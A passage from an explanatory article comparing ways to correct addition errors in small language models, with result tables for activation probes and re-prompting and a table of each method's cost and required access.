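| Two probes, no tolerance | 87.27% | 44.39% | 94.07% | 23.2% |
| Two probes, tolerance of 0.1 | 89.56% | 30.46% | 98.13% | 32.4% |
| One probe for the correct digit | 89.13% | 31.73% | 97.65% | 30.0% |
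| Asking the model again | 79.90% | 0.08% | 99.98% | 26.1% |

Without a tolerance, the method fixed the most wrong digits, but fewer whole sums came out right than with no correction. It also changed some correct digits, and one wrong digit is enough to spoil a sum of ten or more digits. With the tolerance, about two sums in three were still wrong. A user who needs the total would hardly notice the improvement, so the experiment is more useful as evidence about how the model adds than as a way to correct its errors.

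The figures for asking the model again are inconsistent. If the model kept 99.98% of its correct digits and fixed a few wrong ones, accuracy should have stayed at about 86% instead of falling to 79.90%. Wen and colleagues suggest that traces of the first mistake persist in the model's activations and that the new prompt adds noise, but this doesn't resolve the discrepancy. With Gemma-3-4B, asking again lowered digit accuracy only from 72.9% to 71.4%, and the model got slightly more whole sums right. The safest reading is that a second request doesn't reliably help small models, which is consistent with the low correction rate Sun and colleagues found.

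The simpler method, which uses one probe to predict the correct digit, sometimes did better than using two probes. For Gemma-3-4B, it raised the share of correct sums from 31.7% to 37.8%, compared with 35.8% for two probes with a tolerance of 0.1. For Qwen3-8B on 12-digit numbers, the single probe raised the share from 56.3% to 64.4%.

### Cost and access

The methods differ as much in what they require as in how well they work.

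| Method | Extra cost | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Commas or a checklist | A slightly longer prompt | Any chatbot |
| Polynomial prompt | A much longer answer | Any chatbot |
| Majority voting | One full answer per vote | Any chatbot |
| Filtering with a critic | Several answers, and a check of each | Any chatbot, plus a second model as critic |
| Rejection sampling | A check of every passage, and new attempts at rejected ones | Control over how the model continues a partial answer |
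| Probes | Very little per answer, but the probes need training on problems with known answers | The model's activations |
| Position codes for digits | Training a new model | The developer's |

Probes take little compute to run because they are tiny compared with the model. Wen and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single consumer graphics card. But companies such as OpenAI and Google don't give users access to the activations of their commercial models, so only the companies could add probes to their chatbots. They would also need probes for more than addition. Sun and colleagues obtained similar results for subtraction, but multiplication and division remain untested. A probe that detects wrong sums would also miss cases where the model correctly adds the wrong rows.
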